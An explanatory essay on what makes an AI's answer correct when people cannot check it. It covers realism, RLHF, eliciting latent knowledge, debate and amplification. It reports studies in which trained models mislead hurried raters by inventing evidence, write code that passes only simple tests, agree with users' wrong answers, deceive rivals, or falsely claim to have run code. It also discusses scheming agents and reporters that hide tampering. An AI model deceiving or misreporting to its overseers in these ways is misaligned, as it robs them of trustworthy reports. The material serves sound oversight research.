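# What Makes an AI's Answer Correct When No Human Can Check It

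## Answers that people cannot check

AI systems now write programs, proofs, contracts and safety assessments that people can use but cannot check in full. Presumably some of these answers are right and some are wrong. Long before computers, philosophers asked about other subjects what makes an answer right when no one can tell whether it is. It is now an engineering question too, because a developer needs some idea of what "correct" means before training a system to answer correctly, and so does anyone deciding whether to rely on the result.

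Many hard problems have answers that are easy to check. Hardly anyone could find the prime factors of a large number by hand, but anyone with a calculator can multiply two proposed factors and compare the result with the original number. Checking becomes a problem when work takes about as long to check as to produce, or when nobody would know how to check it.

Such work is becoming more common, most visibly in software. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the AI model Claude had written more than 80% of the code being added to the company's codebase as of May 2026, and human review had become a bottleneck. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes 75% or more of their new code, and quotes Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher: "I myself barely look at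 raw code anymore." Advice to programmers has changed too. In *The Code Nobody Reads*, Osmani (2026) takes back a tip from two years earlier to review every generated line, but still wants some review of every change and a person who is responsible for the decision to ship it.

Bodkin and colleagues argue that AI may well produce more output than people can review long before it produces output too clever for them to follow. People who worried about overseeing AI mostly pictured the second problem.

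### A sum, a contract and a safety assessment

Suppose a computer adds two numbers, each a trillion digits long. A person working out one digit of the sum every second, without sleep, would take about 32,000 years to finish. A child who has learned to carry can check any single column, but spot checks are only weak evidence that the whole sum is right. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) gives the odds for a conference schedule. If the schedule has to meet J requirements and the organizer checks one at random, a schedule with a conflict fails the check with probability at least 1/J. For a trillion-digit sum with its carries written out and a mistake in one column, the chance that a random check finds the mistake is one in a trillion.

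*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives the example of training a language model to draft laws or contracts. Misplaced commas in such documents have cost companies and governments millions, so every passage matters. Training also requires a verdict, or label, on each of many drafts, and no developer can pay lawyers to read them all in full. Contracts are also hard to check because their meaning depends on how people interpret them, in the worst case a judge in court.

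In the last case, an AI system reports that a new AI agent is safe. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) calls such a report an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the new agent is not scheming, which means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. Under the plan the paper examines, AI agents do a growing share of the research behind the estimate and eventually assemble the estimate themselves. Nobody can safely run the obvious test, which is to put the new agent where it could do serious harm and watch what it does. Researchers instead rely on indirect evidence, such as honesty tests and readings of the agent's internals, and somebody has to judge how informative that evidence is.

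Other sciences recover from bad judgment because experiments eventually reveal the mistake. Physicists widely believed in the aether, a supposed medium for light waves, until the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's work of 1905 led them to abandon it. But Bowkis and colleagues point out that an over-optimistic safety assessment could lead a company to release a dangerous AI system before anyone finds the mistake. A year without incident after release would be only weak evidence of safety, since a system waiting for a later opportunity to cause harm would also behave well that year.

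### How an answer escapes checking

Sometimes the only obstacle is the amount of work that checking takes. The sum is the clearest example, and much of the unread code is probably similar. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) gives another example, in which a model reads hundreds of pages of company records and outputs a yes or no for each law to indicate whether the company broke it. Checking these short answers means going back to the records.

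Sometimes nobody understands the answer, and more reading would not help. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) give the example of a person trying to judge a move by AlphaGo, the program that outplays the best humans at the board game Go. Anyone can count up the board at the end of a Go game to see who won, but an argument that an AI system is safe has no final score. Bowkis and colleagues expect some such arguments to rest on concepts foreign to human thought. People who write tests for AI systems face a related difficulty. In *Benchmarking at the Edge of Human Comprehension*, Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026) describe a "post-comprehension regime", in which people can no longer reliably write questions hard enough for the best models, confirm a reference answer or judge a whole solution. Even then, they note, a person who cannot certify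 a 50-page proof can often check whether one particular step follows.

People may also be unable to check an answer they understand, because there is no agreed method for judging it. Bowkis and colleagues distinguish crisp tasks, where success is verifiable and experts agree, from fuzzy tasks, where the criteria are unclear and reasonable experts may differ. Fuzziness alone does little harm, since people can recognize a bus in a photograph without being able to state the rule they use. It becomes harmful when human judgment on the task is systematically wrong. Experts can disagree for a long time about how much can be learned about a large model from an experiment on a small, deliberately flawed one, with no procedure to settle the question.

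People sometimes dispute whether there is a fact to check. Suppose two clauses of the contract conflict in circumstances nobody foresaw. One could argue that the contract already has a correct reading, which a court may find or miss, or that it has none until a court rules. The safety assessment raises a similar problem. If it estimates a 3% chance of scheming, then whether or not the new system schemes, the outcome won't prove that number wrong. Bowkis and colleagues ask for calibrated estimates, but calibration is a property of many estimates together (of all the systems given a 3% chance, about 3% should turn out to scheme). It is far from obvious that the evidence determines one right number for a single case. Zhang and colleagues exclude statements without a definite truth value from their model.

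Several of these obstacles can affect the same answer, as they do with the safety assessment, and they call for different remedies. Hiring more reviewers helps when checking takes too much work, but it does little when no reviewer can follow the argument and nothing when the question has no answer.

### What makes an answer correct, and what shows that it is

An answer's correctness standard is whatever makes it right or wrong. It is different from evidence that the answer is right, even when the two occur together. If two computers agree on a trillion-digit sum, their agreement is good evidence that the sum is right. But two computers with the same faulty chip could agree on a wrong sum, and on the ordinary view of arithmetic, their agreement would not make it right.

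A human judgment is evidential if it only indicates that an answer is correct, and constitutive if it makes the answer correct. When a doctor looks at an X-ray and says that the arm is broken, the judgment is evidential, because the bone was broken or whole before anyone looked. A film festival jury's vote is constitutive. The film with the most votes wins the jury prize because it got those votes, and there is no separate fact about which film won that the jury could get wrong.

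Both uses appear in the mathematical work on overseeing AI, sometimes a page apart. Zhang and colleagues treat human judgment as evidence of correctness. They begin with a map that assigns "true" or "false" to every statement under review. Neither the human nor the AI can consult this map, and the human may make mistakes when checking. They prove bounds on the chance that this person accepts a false claim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues, by contrast, write of the contract that "correctness is defined by human judgement", and their formal model follows this definition. It contains a human-judgment oracle, a black box that returns the human verdict on any small question. The right answer to a large question is defined as the output of a fixed set of instructions that consults the oracle, so the right answer may change if the oracle's verdicts change.

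It is hard to hold consistently that human judgment makes an answer correct, rather than just being evidence of correctness. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) also uses an oracle that can stand for human judgment, but it notes that human judgment is error-prone, so the final result should not depend on a few of the oracle's answers. It suggests rephrasing a question, or asking several people and taking the majority answer. This is sensible advice, but a judgment can only be wrong relative to some standard. That standard may be a fact that the individual judgment missed, or a more stable judgment, such as the majority's. Either way, one person's answer is only evidence of what is correct.

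If a hurried rater's approval were enough to make an answer correct, an AI system that learned to please hurried raters would be getting better at answering correctly.

### Training on human feedback

That possibility is live because of the way developers train these systems. The method goes back, in its modern form, to Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They wanted to teach simulated robots and game-playing programs to do things for which nobody could write down a score. So they showed people pairs of video clips, each a second or two long, and asked which clip was better. A second neural network, the reward model, learned to predict the choices. It gives each clip a score r, and the scores determine how likely a person is to prefer clip A to clip B:

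P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

If attempts A and B have equal scores, the person is equally likely to pick either one. If A scores 2 points higher, the person picks A about 88% of the time. The system then practises by trial and error to earn high predicted scores, people compare some of its new attempts, and the cycle repeats. About an hour of human time was enough to teach the system a backflip.

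For Christiano and colleagues, the attraction of learning from human comparisons was that people need only "recognize the desired behavior", not demonstrate it. The method therefore depends on raters recognizing good behavior. People can recognize a backflip, but a rater who compares two long contracts without reading them is judging something other than their quality. Christiano and colleagues allowed for human mistakes by assuming that raters answer at random 10% of the time. Random mistakes tend to average out over many comparisons, but a steady preference for the more confident-sounding draft does not. The reward model learns that preference, and the system then learns to sound confident.

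In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) affects people's judgments of a model's answers. People judged the model's answers before and after this training on two tasks with known answers, questions about long passages and programming problems. They had three minutes for each question and ten for each program. After training, approval rose by between 6 and 14 percentage points depending on the set-up, while correctness barely changed. The judges also became less accurate. In one of the question-answering set-ups, they accepted 41% of the model's wrong answers before it was trained and 65% after. The trained models cherry-picked or invented supporting evidence, and wrote programs that were harder to read and that passed the simple tests a hurried person would try.

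These models were small, and for the programming task the researchers based the reward on the two easiest tests for each problem, after seeing human judges rely on similar tests. The effects may therefore differ in size in other systems, but *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports effects in the same direction. Feedback training raised the share of responses with a perfect rating to more than 80%, and on a test set called Marketplace it also raised the frequency of empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and true but misleading statements. Bowkis and colleagues conclude more generally that training for human approval leaves behind the errors that reviewers are least likely to catch.

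In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, a "wrong" answer to a reading question was one that differed from the official answer, which came from a panel of three to five people with no time limit. The experiment therefore showed that hurried judgment had diverged from careful judgment. People can accept that finding whether they think human judgment constitutes correctness or is only evidence of it. But the researchers could detect the divergence only because a careful panel had already answered the questions, and there may be no such panel for the safety assessment. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes how developers have also begun to replace some human ratings with feedback from AI models. This saves labour but doesn't settle what the AI rater's verdicts have to match.

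### Scalable oversight and four views of correctness

Scalable oversight refers to methods that let a weaker overseer evaluate the work of a more capable AI system. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) adds two conditions: the overseer should need far fewer resources than the system, and the method must stay reliable even when the overseer cannot reproduce the system's reasoning. The best-known proposals are amplification, which splits a hard question into easier ones for assistants to answer, and debate, in which two AI systems argue before a weaker judge. Shah and colleagues want the verdict to be as good as one from a human overseer who understood all of the AI's reasons and could reflect without limit. However, Bodkin and colleagues know of no documented case of a leading AI company using such a protocol in production.

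A method of this kind needs a standard of correctness, and there are four main views of what that standard is. The first is that an answer is correct if it fits the facts, regardless of what any checker thinks or could find out. The second is that the correct answer is the one human judgment would reach with enough assistance. The third, which the philosopher Saul Kripke found in Ludwig Wittgenstein, is that talk of correctness rests on agreement in a community's practice, with no further fact behind it. The fourth is that an answer is correct if it passes a suitable checking procedure. For example, Marro and colleagues count an answer as correct if no critic produces a verified error in it within a fixed budget.

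## The view that an answer is correct whatever any checker thinks

Philosophers call the first of these views realism. A realist about a subject treats human judgment only as evidence of the correct answer. A realist about contracts, for example, thinks that a clause is void or valid before any lawyer reads it. People wrote the statute that voids the clause, but once the statute is in force, the clause is void even if the lawyers on both sides overlook it. Similarly, a realist about safety thinks that a new AI agent either is scheming or isn't, whatever its assessors conclude.

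The discovery of Neptune shows why the view is attractive. By 1846 astronomers had inferred the existence of another planet from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, and had calculated where it should be. On the night of 23–24 September, Johann Galle found Neptune about one degree from the calculated position. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) uses Neptune as an example of something hidden from everyone until somebody had the right instrument. Galle's observation did not change where Neptune was, so the calculation must have been about a degree off before anyone could have known it.

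Checkers can also all be wrong at once. Suppose the wind gauge at a weather station jams and shows no wind, as in another example from Friedl and colleagues. Ten people who read the gauge will say that the air is still, and any AI system trained to match their answers will say the same. If a gale is blowing, all of them are wrong. Someone who thinks that checkers' verdicts make an answer correct can reply that a better-placed checker would have disagreed, but this works only if there is one. The realist doesn't need a better-placed checker to explain the error, because on the realist's view the gale itself makes the answer wrong.

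Realists don't have to claim that every question has an answer. They can accept that two conflicting clauses leave a case undecided, or that the evidence doesn't determine a single correct probability of scheming. Their view is most convincing for concrete questions about what happened or will happen.

### The diamond in the vault

AI researchers know the realist's problem mainly through a thought experiment from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit research group. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an AI system that protects a diamond by operating a vault full of sensors and machinery. The system's core is a predictor, which uses the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions to predict the footage that would follow. People judge which predicted footage looks good, and the system carries out the corresponding actions.

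Many of these action sequences are too complicated for a person to follow. Some would stop a thief, but others would tamper with the camera or swap the diamond for a fake, and the predicted footage would look just as good. A predictor that correctly forecasts a picture of a diamond after a theft must somehow have accounted for the tampering, and in that sense it "knows" the diamond is gone. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training a model to report what it knows in cases like this.

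The obvious approach is to add a second output, the reporter, which can use the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People train the reporter on simple cases where they are sure of the answer, and hope it stays honest on harder ones. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce.

The direct translator describes the situation as the predictor represents it. If the predictor represents what is at each point in space, the translator locates the diamond and outputs "in the vault" or "in a robber's pack". The human simulator uses the predicted footage and the actions to infer what a person who saw them would believe, and outputs that.

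| What happens | What a person would say: is the diamond there? | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | No | No | No |
| A thief leaves an obvious fake | No | No | No |
| A thief leaves a perfect fake | Yes | No | Yes |

Only the first three rows can supply reliable training data, because people would label the fourth wrongly. Training adjusts a model to reduce its loss, a number that measures how far its answers are from the labels. If the translator and the simulator give the same answer in every training case, they have the same loss, and adding more cases of the same kind would not change that. If people mislabel even one training case in a way the simulator predicts, the simulator has the lower loss.

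With better checkers, the problem remains in harder cases. For example, a trusted person could plan the tampering and then label the footage knowing what happened. Those labels would penalize a reporter that imitates an ordinary observer, but not one that imitates an observer who checks for every trick a person could think of. AI assistants could then teach people about tricks they would never have thought of. Even assuming that debate and amplification produce honest assistants, Christiano and colleagues argue that explaining to people some of what the predictor learned from data may take far more computing power than learning it did. A reporter could then match the best-informed humans and still miss a theft.

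Christiano and colleagues look for training methods that would work even in the worst case, so they reject a method if they find one plausible way it could fail. They don't claim the failure is likely. They find it plausible that training would produce the translator, since the predictor has already inferred what is going on and the reporter only has to put it into words.

### Work on the problem in 2025 and 2026

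Friedl and colleagues have since proved a formal version of this worry. They call an answer truthful if it matches the facts, and honest if it gives the value that the AI system considers most probable. They prove that for a capable enough system with enough information, the honest answers are exactly the truthful ones. They then consider an evaluator who rewards answers that match the evaluator's own best guess. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that a system can learn to predict, every system that performs optimally under all conditions simulates the evaluator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce a simulator, provided that the training process isn't biased toward some equally capable systems over others.

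This rules out a guarantee based on behavior alone, but it does not show how often training goes wrong. Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, cite evidence that neural networks tend to learn simpler patterns first, and the truth may be a simpler pattern than the raters' scattered mistakes. But "agree with the user" is a simple pattern too. Harris and colleagues tried telling a model during training how easily its evaluator was swayed, then telling it in use that the evaluator could not be swayed. On one-digit sums, the model accepted users' wrong answers about 22% of the time, compared with 48% after ordinary training on the same flawed rewards. Three of the nine training runs did not show the effect.

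Other researchers examine the model's internal activity instead of its answers. They often use a probe, a simple classifier meant to detect from this activity whether a statement is true. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows that probes can have the same ambiguity as the two reporters. In Jayabahu's game, the model is given a secret 0 or 1, which it should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. With allies, the true value and the answer the game calls for are always the same, so a probe fitted only on those conversations could be detecting either one.

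Jayabahu scored the probes on a scale where 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance and 0 is perfectly backwards. On a model trained to deceive rivals every time, the probe fitted on conversations with allies scored 0.006 on conversations with rivals. A probe fitted on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000, so the truth could still be read from the model. In another model, two probes that were both perfect on conversations with allies scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same conversations with rivals.

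The remedy was to fit the probe on cases where the true answer differs from the expected one, using the true answers as labels. Nobody has those labels for the perfect fake. The game was also easier because the prompt stated the secret value, and the successful probe may just have detected a stored copy of it.

Probes face another difficulty because models learn mostly from human writing. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) warns that truth probes probably pick up an overlap between fact and widely accepted belief. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) tried to separate truth from expectation by telling a model to pretend to be a dishonest person, so that the false statement was the expected one. Probes that had generalized well across five kinds of truth did poorly on this test.

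*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) does without human labels by searching for a set of labels that fit together according to the model itself. This is attractive where people are poor judges. In one test, guessing which of two blog posts a man had written, human labels were right only 60% of the time, and the models could do much better. But when the "better" poem was secretly defined as the one that mentioned the sun, the method did no better than chance, because it can only find distinctions that already stand out to the model.

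Truth may not be the distinction that stands out most. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested methods of this kind, along with methods that train on easy questions and rely on the training to carry over to hard ones. In a test where the task was to sort political statements by factual accuracy, most of the methods sorted them by political leaning. No method was reliable across the tests, and combining several helped only somewhat.

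In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose a system whose training data would record "someone claimed x" separately from "x", so that a question about x would be about the world and not what people say about it. They say what the data-sorting step must achieve, but don't yet give an algorithm for it.

ARC is still working on the problem. Its follow-up, *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, aims to tell when a model predicts that the diamond will stay and when it predicts that someone will tamper with the cameras. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Paul Christiano describes a plan to explain step by step why a network behaves as it does in training, then use that explanation to predict its behavior elsewhere. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

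Nobody has solved the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), and even a solution would only give the realist better evidence about whether an answer is correct. The model's beliefs may be wrong even if they are reported honestly.

### Dummett's challenge

The vault story depends on people understanding what it would mean for the diamond to be gone when nobody can tell. The philosopher Michael Dummett asked how anyone could understand a standard that goes beyond every possible check. His example was the sentence "Jones was brave", said of a dead man who never faced danger. A realist may insist that Jones either was brave or was not. A modern equivalent is the claim that an AI system would have seized control if it had not been deleted before it had the chance.

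Dummett's argument starts from what it takes to understand a sentence. On the realist account, a speaker understands "Jones was brave" by knowing what would make it true. But children learn such sentences from adults who use them in situations both can recognize, and they show that they understand by asserting the sentence when there is evidence for it and withdrawing it when the evidence fails. Nothing in the learning or the use seems to involve a fact beyond all evidence, so it is hard to say what it means to know that such a fact would make the sentence true. Dummett concluded that to understand a sentence is to know what would establish it, and that a sentence can be true only if someone could in principle establish it.

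This is rather like the vault problem with people in the reporter's place. Everyone learned the word "true" on cases they could check, where "true" and "what a careful checker would accept" go together. Why think that people picked up the first meaning and not the second? (Kripke's scepticism goes further, and asks what could fix the meaning even of "plus".)

A realist can answer that people learn words separately and then combine them. Someone who understands "diamond", "vault" and "nobody will ever find out" can understand a sentence built from all three without ever having come across such a case. Dummett could reply that speakers combine their knowledge of what counts as evidence. I doubt either side can settle the matter by pointing to how people talk.

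But the challenge affects fewer AI cases than it may seem to. Someone could in principle work out the trillion-digit sum, or open the vault and examine the diamond, so Dummett can allow that these questions have answers even if every actual checker gets them wrong. The challenge is serious for claims like the one about Jones, but it doesn't support defining correctness as the verdict of the overseers a company happens to have.

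### Fitch's argument

In its simplest form, Dummett's view is that every truth is knowable. In 1963 the logician Frederic Fitch published a short proof that this leads to an absurd conclusion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitch's Paradox of Knowability* (2002), the proof came from an anonymous referee in 1945, later identified as the logician Alonzo Church.

Take the trillion-digit sum again, and suppose that its middle digit is a 7 but nobody ever works it out. Let p be "the middle digit is a 7". Write Kp for "someone, at some time, knows that p", ◇ for "it is possible that", ¬ for "not", ∧ for "and" and → for "if … then". The proof then runs as follows:

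1. Every truth is knowable: p → ◇Kp, whatever statement p is. This is the principle on trial.
2. Suppose that some truth stays unknown forever: p ∧ ¬Kp. Here, the digit is a 7 and nobody ever knows that it is.
3. Line 2 is itself a truth, so by line 1 it is knowable: ◇K(p ∧ ¬Kp).
4. Now suppose that someone does know it: K(p ∧ ¬Kp).
5. Anyone who knows two things together knows each of them: Kp ∧ K¬Kp.
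6. People can know only what is true, so the second half of line 5 gives ¬Kp. Together with the first half, that is a contradiction: Kp ∧ ¬Kp.
7. So nobody knows the statement in line 2. Lines 4 to 6 used only general principles about logic and knowledge, so nobody could know it in any circumstances: ¬◇K(p ∧ ¬Kp).
8. Line 7 contradicts line 3. If line 1 is right, the supposition in line 2 must be false, and no truth stays unknown forever: ¬(p ∧ ¬Kp).
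9. So every truth is known, by someone at some time: p → Kp.

In the example, if anyone worked out the digit, the claim that nobody ever knows it would be false. So nobody can know the whole statement, though it can be true.

Almost nobody accepts line 9, because there are surely sums that nobody will ever do, and those sums still have correct answers. The proof therefore counts against any definition that equates all truth with what someone could check. The steps still work if "knows" is replaced with "has correctly verified", and the conclusion is then that every correct answer is verified by someone at some time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that related arguments work even for weaker notions such as rational belief, which can be mistaken.

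### Repairs to the principle

One repair is to switch to intuitionistic logic, which Dummett favored for other reasons. It does not allow the step from "not not-A" to "A", so it blocks the move from line 8 to line 9. But as Tennant (2002) notes, it still follows that any proposition nobody ever knows to be true is false. That is hard to believe, since a fragment of Roman pottery could be buried somewhere even if nobody ever knows it is there.

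The other main repairs limit which truths have to be knowable. Tennant's version covers only what he calls Cartesian statements, those for which "someone knows that p" is not self-contradictory. Line 6 shows that the statement in line 2 is not Cartesian, so the principle no longer applies to it. Dummett's 2001 version covers only basic statements, which have no logical parts, and builds up the rest from them. On this version, "the digit is a 7 and nobody ever knows it" is true if the digit is knowable and nobody ever knows it, even if nobody could know the whole statement.

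Tennant objects that Dummett's restriction leaves out many complex statements that people can plainly know. Critics of both restrictions complain that the only reason to adopt either one is to escape Fitch's proof. Tennant replies that realists and their opponents disagree about whether the subject matter itself can make a truth unknowable, not about logical oddities like line 2. The restricted principle still implies that it cannot.

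The philosopher Timothy Williamson tried to revive the paradox against Tennant's version. Let p be "there is Roman pottery at that spot", and let n be the number of books on Williamson's desk. His example is the statement "p, and if anyone ever knows that p, then n is even". If the pottery is there and nobody ever knows it, this statement is true, because the condition after "if" is never met. Tennant's principle then seems to make the statement knowable. But anyone who knew it would also know p, so n would have to be even. Since n is a fixed number, if it could be even, it is even. The same argument with "odd" in place of "even" shows that n is odd. Tennant answered that one of the two statements is not Cartesian. If n is 13, for example, knowing the first statement would require 13 to be even, which is logically impossible.

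Whoever is right about the books, the restrictions don't affect ordinary cases. "The clause is void" and "the agent is scheming" don't have the form of line 2, so Fitch's proof cannot show that they might be unknowable truths. The proof defeats the simple definition of truth as checkability, but it doesn't establish realism about contracts or AI systems. A restricted definition doesn't help a developer much either, because it counts a fact as knowable if anyone could discover it at any time by any means, including scientists a century from now with instruments not yet invented.

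### A standard that nobody can consult

The practical objection to realism is that developers cannot train a system on a fact they cannot observe. In the mathematical model that Friedl and colleagues use, the reward in training can depend only on what the developers can observe. If they cannot observe whether the diamond is there, the reward can depend on the footage or on their own guesses, but not directly on the diamond. A realist and an anti-realist with the same cameras and raters could run the same training, so the realist's standard seems to make no difference to training.

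Realists can reply that the standard tells developers what a good check has to track. A check tracks a fact if its verdict would be different were the fact different. Judged this way, a rise in approval from hurried raters is no improvement unless the answers are also more often right. It also makes sense to look for cases where the truth and the tempting answer differ, even if they are rare. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026), which trains one model to detect what another believes, includes tests in which an assistant claims to have run code that it never ran. (Success on such known answers may not carry over to unknown ones.)

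Someone who defines correctness by better-informed human judgment could adopt much of this advice, since a better-informed judge would also want to know about the code. Realism doesn't provide a way to check answers, as shown by the fact that ELK is still unsolved, but it does give a reason to choose evidence carefully. If a thief can fool two cameras with the same fake, the second camera adds nothing, however clear its picture. A scale under the diamond might help more if the fake has a different weight.

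## The view that the correct answer is what assisted human judgment would say

Under realism, whether an answer is correct depends on a fact that developers cannot check. The second view instead defines the correct answer as the one people would give if they had enough help. The definition includes help because few people would define correctness as whatever a hurried, unaided rater approves.

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) describes informally how much help might be enough. Suppose someone could point out all of a person's biases in a way that helped the person avoid them, and the person had access to all the world's knowledge and unlimited time to think. The right answer could then be the one this person would give. The paper calls this "reflective equilibrium", a philosophers' term for the point where further reflection would not change someone's judgments. Nobody can put a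 real person in that position, but two procedures, amplification and debate, might come closer to it than asking people directly.

### Amplification

Suppose a city has to choose between two designs for a public transit system. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, point out that the usual sources of training data are poor here. People's own judgments of the designs may be far from the best possible, and results from real transit systems take ten years to come in. Amplification builds up the training data from easier questions instead:

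1. A person receives a question, such as which design is better, and thinks of a smaller question that would help, such as which one costs more.
2. A copy of an AI assistant answers the smaller question. The person can ask more questions in the same way, for example about risks or about which neighborhoods each design serves.
3. The person reads the answers and uses them to answer the original question.
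4. Developers train the assistant to give that answer when it receives the original question directly.
5. The cycle starts again with the improved assistant.

At first the assistant's answers are random, so the person can answer only what they could have answered alone. The assistant learns to copy these simple answers. With the assistant's help, the person can then answer slightly harder questions, the assistant learns to copy those answers too, and the cycle repeats. To save human time, a second model learns to imitate how the person splits questions and combines answers, and it does most of this work. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) uses Amp(M) to denote a person answering questions with access to a model M. In this notation, amplification means repeatedly training M to imitate Amp(M).

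This process has no answer key. According to Christiano and colleagues, what makes an answer good is "only implicit in how a human decides to combine the answers to subquestions". They add that where there is no external measure of quality, the way of splitting a question can define the task. On this view, human judgment is what makes an answer correct. Taken literally, this means that if people working through all the smaller questions would prefer the first design, it is better, even if its trains later run empty.

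Christiano and colleagues tested the training cycle on five computational puzzles. In one, a rule repeatedly rearranges 64 items, and the task is to find where an item ends up. Its position after 20 rearrangements can be found by asking where it is after 10, and then where an item in that position would be after 10 more. Amplification learned all five puzzles almost as quickly as ordinary training on the true answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the procedure that split the questions, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of examples. But that procedure was a hand-written program, not a person, and a computer could work out the answer to every puzzle independently. The experiments are therefore good evidence that the cycle can be stable, but they don't show that people can usefully split up a question about transit.

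If all goes well, the assistant ends up behaving roughly like an enormous team of copies of the person. In *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018), Paul Christiano describes the ideal version of this team. A man called Hugh has a machine that answers questions exactly as he would if he could use the machine. In effect, Hugh can consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. HCH stands for "humans consulting HCH".

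HCH is easiest to picture as a tree. Hugh, at the top, wants to know whether a contract protects his client. He asks one copy of himself whether the payment terms are sound and another whether the client can get out of the deal. Each of them asks further copies about particular clauses. The copies at the bottom get questions they can answer alone, and they pass their answers back up the tree. Christiano thought HCH was the best precise account available of "a human's enlightened judgment", though he also said it had plenty of problems.

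### Debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a way to use such a tree without visiting all of it. Two AI systems each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which system gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, and training rewards each system for winning.

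Their example is a question about where to go on vacation. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. If Alice has no answer to that, Bob wins.

The debate never covers the beaches or the weather, because each side picks the line of argument it expects to win. The rules differ from those of a school debating contest. A debater who changes answers halfway (to Hawaii, say) loses, and a debater can win by refuting one of the opponent's points, even if the opponent made several. Alice and Bob may also give the same answer, so neither has to defend a falsehood.

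Irving and colleagues use prime numbers to explain why one line of argument can tell the judge something about all the others. There are 82,025 primes below 1,048,576 (2^20). Suppose Alice claims there are 82,026. She must then state how many are in each half of the range. Her two figures must add up to 82,026, so at least one is wrong. Bob points to a wrong one, and Alice has to divide that half in the same way. After 20 rounds they are arguing about a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime. The judge has done some addition and tested one number out of about a million. If Alice had told the truth at the start, Bob could not have won, whichever halves he challenged.

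The same tree can be much deeper for amplification than for debate. If a person can only compare two vacation spots at a time, finding the best of 1,000 takes about ten levels of questions, because each level halves the number of candidates. In a debate, Alice names one place, Bob wins by naming a better one, and the person only has to compare those two. This relies on Bob being able to find the better place. More generally, it relies on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. They regard that claim as an empirical matter, to be tested separately for each kind of question.

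### The full procedure

A debate is a shortcut for the full procedure, in which people answer every small question in the tree and someone combines all the answers. For Irving and colleagues, the whole tree makes an answer correct, and a single path chosen by strong opponents is evidence of what the whole tree would show. A debate can therefore go wrong in two ways. It may fail to reach the answer that the full procedure would give, for instance because neither side can find the flaw in a bad argument with reasonable effort. Or it may reach that answer, and the answer may be bad. Only the second failure is a problem for using the full procedure as a standard of correctness.

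Brown-Cohen and colleagues put the full procedure into mathematical form. Their model has three parts:

- x is the problem, such as a draft contract.
- O is the human-judgment oracle. Given a small question z, it returns a verdict O(z), which is 1 for yes and 0 for no.
- M is a fixed set of instructions for dealing with x. Following M may involve putting questions to O, and it ends in a 1 or a 0, written M^O(x).

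The correct answer to x is yes if and only if M^O(x) = 1.

Suppose the contract has 5,000 clauses. M might be an instruction to ask whether each clause does what the client wanted and whether each pair of clauses conflicts, and to output 1 only if there are no problems. That makes 12,502,500 questions. At a minute each, a lawyer working 2,000 hours a year would need more than a century to answer them. In a debate, the critic would point to one bad clause or one conflicting pair, and the lawyer would only have to check that.

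If people's verdict on one pair of clauses changes from "no conflict" to "conflict", M^O(x) changes from 1 to 0, and the contract goes from correct to incorrect, although its text has not changed. In this model, the full procedure cannot be mistaken about the contract. *How to Avoid Debate* uses the same example and describes correctness as "dictated by human judgment". Zhang and colleagues, who use a separate truth map in their model, point out that both papers treat human judgments as defining what is correct.

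A realist can still use the mathematics. The proofs still work if O is an instrument that is usually right about a clause and M^O(x) is only the best available estimate of the correct answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues let the oracle include search results and sensor readings alongside human judgment. If one of those sensors is the jammed wind gauge from the weather station, M^O(x) may be "the air is still" during a gale. It would be strange to call that answer correct just because the formula defines it as correct.

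Most of the human judgments this definition relies on are never made. In training, the debaters predict how people would answer the oracle's questions, and only the judge's few questions go to actual raters. Once the system is in use, no human takes part in judging, and users accept one model's answer unless its opponent points out a flaw.

### What Google DeepMind asks for

Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind call their version of this aim amplified oversight. They want human feedback to be as good as that of an ideal overseer who understands all of the AI system's reasons and has "unlimited ability to reflect on the correct decision".

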